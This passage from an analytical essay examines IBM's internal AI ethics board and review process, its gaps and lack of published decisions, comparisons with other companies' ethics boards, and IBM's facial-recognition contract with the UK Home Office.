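IBM also planned to use agents in its governance programme. In 2025 Cox told Brown that the system should recommend ways to reduce a risk and then act on the user's decision, and Brown wrote that these features would arrive later that year. This could save reviewers a lot of routine work, but the agents would also need review, because an agent that gives bad advice about risk could repeat the mistake across many projects.

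IBM sells clients software that puts agents, models and data in one inventory, with approval workflows and built-in responsible technology assessments. The product shows how IBM thinks a company should control agents, but not how many of IBM's own agents have gone through the ethics review.

### Where the process can fail

The review can't help if a team never reports its project. IBM relies mainly on PIMS to prevent this, which is supposed to register every new AI system that goes into production. All employees also receive some AI ethics education each year and can raise concerns through internal reporting channels, according to IBM's *Responsible business governance*.

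Registering AI systems only when they go into production still leaves gaps. HR could try the promotion tool on a few hundred employees and call it a pilot, and some of them might lose promotions before the tool went into production. IBM could reduce this risk by requiring registration before any test that affects real people. A team could also fail to recognise that a feature in software it bought is AI.

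In a 2026 IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70% said AI deployments were outpacing their IT departments' ability to track them, according to Particle News' *Enterprises scale AI faster than controls, IBM study says*. This suggests that an inventory of AI systems can fall behind even when executives know they need one. The survey doesn't establish how well IBM tracks its own systems, and IBM sells software for the problem.

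Another weakness is that focal points judge the work of colleagues in their own unit. They understand the work, which helps them find problems, but they may also want the unit to meet its targets or be reluctant to delay a project run by someone senior. IBM acknowledges in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* that much of its AI governance depends on the focal points.

IBM lets focal points refer cases to the central board and lets employees see the results of reviews. Both safeguards help, but a focal point under pressure could still describe a project too favourably or decide that it needs no further review. To detect this, someone from another unit could review a random sample of the cases that focal points settled alone. IBM's main public accounts of the process do not mention such a check.

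Even an honest review can become out of date. IBM monitors live models for fairness, quality and drift, meaning changes in a model's performance or in the data it receives. If the promotion tool began to favour one group after a reorganisation, this monitoring could detect the change. IBM's records also let staff check that teams have made the corrections they promised.

It might not detect a change of purpose. If HR started using the same scores to choose people for redundancy, the model, data and accuracy could all stay the same while the consequences became much worse. The focal point should have considered this secondary use at the start, but a warning in the original review won't prevent it unless the system restricts who can see the scores or somebody has to approve each new purpose.

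### What IBM does not publish

IBM does not publish how many use cases the board has reviewed, changed or refused. The 2020 fever-detection case shows that the board can refuse a client, but not how often it does. A count of refusals alone could mislead, because a good focal point may persuade teams to fix or abandon bad projects early. Outsiders would learn more if IBM also reported how many cases focal points settled, how many went to the board and how many changed as a result.

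IBM's public accounts of the board don't give its voting rules either, so it might decide by majority or consensus, or leave the final decision to the chairs. IBM also hasn't said whether members must abstain when the board considers a project from their own department. Because the board is made up of department leaders, such a rule could change the outcome of a close case.

IBM has also not said who can overrule the Responsible Technology Board, or whether a business unit can appeal. The Policy Advisory Committee oversees the board and may well have the power to overrule it. IBM's directors oversee the company's risk management, and managers regularly report major risks to them. IBM's description of this arrangement doesn't mention the Responsible Technology Board, so a shareholder can't tell whether directors would hear about a serious disagreement over AI.

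In 2026 the National Center for Public Policy Research, a shareholder, asked IBM's board of directors for a report on how the company removes bias from its AI models. It worried that trying to equalise outcomes would make the models less accurate. In IBM's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the directors opposed the request, arguing that IBM already published the information. They cited IBM's score of 95%, the highest of any company, in Stanford University's transparency index for foundation models.

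That score is good evidence that IBM is open about its models, but someone could know how IBM trained a model and still not know whether the ethics board had approved its use for promotions. The proposal did not ask for the board's decisions or voting rules. Shareholders rejected it with 97.6% of the votes, according to results published by Boardroom Alpha.

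## What IBM tells other companies to copy and how outsiders judge ethics boards

IBM publishes little about what its ethics board decides, but it does tell other companies how to set up a similar system. In November 2024 IBM listed five practices it had developed since 2019:

- Put people responsible for AI ethics in every business unit, supported by a network of volunteers.
- Train employees according to their jobs and how much they already know about AI.
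- Assess the risks of AI systems and offer ways to reduce them.
- Build governance tools into the development and use of AI, and automate the work where appropriate.
- Adapt existing processes, such as privacy programmes, to cover new rules on AI.

The first and fourth practices make the most sense for a company of IBM's size. A firm with 200 employees and six AI systems doesn't need a focal point in each department, because one person can talk to every team. It can also track its AI systems in a spreadsheet.

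The other three work on a smaller scale. A small firm can teach its hiring managers about the mistakes their screening software tends to make, and it can look up risks in IBM's free AI Risk Atlas. It can't easily copy IBM's training of other companies, because a small customer has little power to make its suppliers take a course. IBM set out to train 1,000 of its technology suppliers in ethics by 2025 and had reached more than 600 by the end of 2023.

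Reusing privacy processes probably helps small firms most. Many already have to record what personal data they hold and why, so they can add questions about AI to the same form. But a privacy form only covers systems that use personal data. It would miss a chatbot that collects none but could seriously harm customers by telling them the wrong dose of a medicine.

IBM's list doesn't include an ethics board, although Montgomery wrote in the same document that one can play "a critical role". It also leaves out publishing decisions and asking outsiders to check them. A director couldn't use the list to decide whether to set up a board, the question Mantas raised in 2019.

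### The Forum and Gartner case studies

In September 2021 the World Economic Forum published a favourable study of IBM that it wrote with the Markkula Center, an applied ethics institute at Santa Clara University. It was the second in a series, after one on Microsoft. Brian Green of the Markkula Center and Daniel Lim of the Forum wrote in their summary that the series features organisations that have made "meaningful contributions" to technology ethics. Studies of organisations chosen this way can show how a promising process works, but not how often such processes fail.

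Green and Lim drew three lessons from IBM: trust employees to act ethically, turn principles into practical tools, and work with universities and other outside groups. They thought the lessons applied to any organisation, though they acknowledged that IBM's size lets it spend more on them. They did not report whether IBM's systems had become fairer or safer, and left measuring successes and failures for later.

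The research firm Gartner published a case study of IBM in September 2023. According to IBM, Gartner's researchers found that companies need a clear process for legal and ethical review because abstract principles don't provide one. They presented IBM's committees and focal points as an example. IBM's account includes no figures on harms prevented or projects changed.

Montgomery and Rossi, who co-chaired the ethics board at the time, wrote that account. They went on to promote watsonx.governance, which IBM was about to release, and IBM's consulting services. According to a notice at the end, Gartner does not endorse the vendors in its research, and its publications contain opinions, not statements of fact.

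The Forum also had ties to IBM. Mantas sat on its Global AI Council, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, co-chaired an alliance of more than 100 organisations that promoted the use of AI in the public interest, according to IBM. IBM took part in several other Forum initiatives. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which IBM co-founded, recommended the Forum's study as "independent".

These ties don't make the findings wrong. IBM does have focal points and toolkits, and a researcher would need the company's cooperation to learn how they work in practice. But a reviewer with fewer ties might have pressed harder for a list of rejected projects. Ganapini was working with Rossi's team when she summarised the study favourably, but even she argued that companies can be fully trustworthy only if there are also independent oversight bodies, clear laws and an informed public.

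### How IBM's board compares with other designs

Schuett and colleagues identify five choices a company must make when it sets up an ethics board. They wrote mainly for companies developing the most advanced AI, and judged each option by how much it could reduce risks to society. IBM's board looks like this on each of them:

| Choice | Main options | IBM's board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise leaders, oversee AI projects, interpret principles, guard against extreme risks, select directors | Reviews use cases and applies IBM's principles |
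| Legal structure | Part of the company or a separate legal entity | Part of the company |
| Members | Employees or outsiders, full-time or part-time | About 20 department leaders in 2021 |
| Decision-making | Voting rules, and decisions that are advisory or enforceable | Decides cases, but IBM publishes no voting rules |
| Resources | Money, information and outside expertise | Focal points and a project office; budget unpublished |

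A board's independence depends most on its legal structure. Managers can remove the members of an internal board or close it, while an external board is harder to control. Meta, for example, used a separate trust and company to set up its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Even a contract with an external board may not force a company to obey the board, because a company that breaks the contract typically has to pay compensation but can still go ahead. Rights under company law are stronger. For example, the AI company Anthropic created a trust with special shares that let the trust elect some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually most of them. IBM has described no comparable power for its ethics board.

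Schuett and colleagues also suggest that an ethics board's defining job is to advise and monitor the board of directors. IBM's ethics board reports to senior managers instead.

IBM's choice of members has clearer advantages. Senior people find it easier to get information and influence decisions, and department leaders can carry out decisions in their own departments. The existing boards in the paper have between 5 and 22 members, so IBM's is fairly large. That gives it a wider range of expertise but makes agreement harder. The paper concludes that most of a board's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to do the job, which an organisation chart can't show.

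### Can an internal board restrain its company?

The main objection to internal boards is that the company appoints the members, pays them and can ignore them. If the board blocks only projects the company was willing to abandon anyway, it may serve as ethics washing, which improves the company's reputation without changing what it does. Outsiders will struggle to detect this when the company keeps the board's decisions secret.

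Rights activists made much the same argument in Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), adding that competition limits how open companies can be. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe favoured external oversight. He said transparent and independent company committees could be better than any other solution, but he didn't think they were realistic.

The best reply is that insiders see projects early, when they are still easy to change. A regulator or journalist may learn of a harmful system only after it has rejected thousands of people. In 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google thought the market for such systems could be worth billions of dollars a year.

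An internal committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project. They feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination, as in Mantas's loan example. They also ruled out all other deals involving creditworthiness until Google could solve the problem. No outsider could have stopped the project at that stage, because outsiders didn't know about it.

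This is good evidence that an internal committee can turn down profitable work. It is weaker evidence that a committee could stop something its company already depends on, because Google gave up a possible market rather than an existing business. The account also comes from Google's own executives, and companies have more reason to publicise a principled refusal than a questionable approval.

External boards have also had problems. In 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI whose members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Employees petitioned for their removal, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, too soon to show whether outsiders would have improved the company's decisions. Google had chosen the outside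 members itself and could dismiss them all.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, lasted three years. Axon paid board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board officially met twice a year. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned, which effectively ended it.

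Axon's case supports both sides. The board's members were outsiders, yet the company could still bypass them. A board that meets twice a year also depends on managers to tell it what is coming. But Axon's members could resign publicly and keep their main jobs, whereas an IBM executive who left the ethics board in protest would still work for the people they had criticised.

A company could have both kinds of board. The German software company SAP has an internal steering committee on AI ethics and an external advisory panel, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). To avoid what happened at Axon, a company would have to tell its external panel about sensitive projects before announcing them.

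### IBM and facial recognition

Facial recognition is the hardest public test of IBM's principles. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Krishna told the US Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the decision the boldest move yet by a big technology company against discriminatory uses of the technology.

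In his letter, Krishna also opposed using any technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. That September, IBM warned that "one-to-many" matching, which compares a picture of one person with a whole database, was the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for such abuses.

Three years later, IBM agreed to provide a system that does one-to-many matching to the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration and policing. The contract is dated 28 June 2023, according to the award notice (Home Office, 2023). The Home Office first valued it at £65.7 million, then corrected this to £54.7 million before tax. IBM was to take over a biometric matching platform that Fujitsu had built, according to WRAL TechWire (2023).

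The notice divides the project into five stages, and the early ones involve fingerprints. The third adds a face-matching algorithm for immigration to the platform and prepares for police use, and the fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement".

Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied that the contract broke the 2020 commitment. Mufti said IBM still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition or support its use for mass surveillance. The platform would help police and immigration services identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. It couldn't accept video, which a system would typically need to pick out faces in a crowd.

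Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. His position would rule out the contract no matter how carefully IBM designed it.

IBM can reasonably argue that it kept to the exact wording of its promise, since a platform built for one government is not a general-purpose product that anyone can buy, and searching a database for a suspect is different from scanning a crowd. But IBM had itself singled out one-to-many matching as especially dangerous. Many people who heard in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would not have expected it to build such a system for immigration officers and police.

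In early 2022, IBM also removed the web post containing Krishna's letter, according to TechSpot, which checked archived copies. Mufti still relied on the commitment the following year, so the removal doesn't show that IBM had abandoned it.

IBM's present role in police face matching is less clear. The Home Office says IBM's contract runs until June 2028. But the ministry's *accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) says it chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for its new national police service. IBM's software therefore may not decide which faces match, though IBM could still provide the platform on which Idemia's algorithm runs.

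The ethics board's part in all this is mostly unknown. Early in the pandemic, it refused the client who wanted to detect fevers and face coverings. Euronews reports that IBM withdrew from facial recognition six months after that refusal. If Euronews is referring to the June 2020 letter, the timing can't be right, because the pandemic had begun only a few months earlier. There is no public evidence that the board proposed the withdrawal.

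Mufti's defence of the British contract doesn't mention the board either, and outsiders can't tell whether the board approved the contract or never saw it. If the board approved it, its reasons would show how it interprets the 2020 commitment. If the board never saw it, IBM's review missed one of the company's most sensitive projects.

In Britain, some oversight may soon come from outside the companies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced government plans for an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. A watchdog could examine how police use a system after IBM delivers it, while IBM's ethics board is better placed to question the contract before IBM signs it.

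### Recent evidence on company oversight

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a polling firm's survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Eighty per cent said an AI-related incident had reached their board of directors or top management in the past year. The incidents included AI agent failures, exposed data, bad decisions and security breaches.

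Only 40% of the organisations with such an incident, or about 32% of everyone surveyed, reported "a change to AI governance policy or framework" in response. The other 60% didn't necessarily ignore the problem, since some may have had a sound policy that an employee failed to follow. The survey also combines directors with top managers, so its results can't show how many incidents reached the people Mantas was addressing in 2019.

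Of the executives, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated AI committee there. It was much less clear who was responsible when an AI agent caused harm. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Executives also disagreed about who should be legally liable for serious harm, a question Mantas had told directors to raise with management. As with its earlier surveys, IBM sells products and advice for the problems it reported.

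The World Benchmarking Alliance is a non-profit organisation that assesses companies' effects on society. It assessed 2,000 companies across the economy, according to its *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026), but its findings on AI come from 200 technology companies. It found AI ethics committees or similar bodies at 19 of the 200 in 2023 and at 41 in 2024.

Companies have been slower to explain what such bodies do. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 77 of the 200 companies in its latest assessment had published AI principles, but only 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed the effects of its AI on human rights. The Alliance measures what companies disclose, so some may do better work than they publish, but the public can't check work that isn't disclosed.

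Some companies publish more. SAP requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. The number shows that SAP uses its process, but not how many projects the company changed or declined. IBM could publish a similar figure without revealing anything about its clients.

Microsoft went further after shareholders objected to its work for government agencies. It hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the human rights effects of technology it licensed to law enforcement, and published the findings and recommendations. The Alliance considers this the only assessment that comes close to its standard. A similar assessment of the Home Office contract could show the public whether IBM's ethics board reviewed the platform, what risks it found and what safeguards it required.
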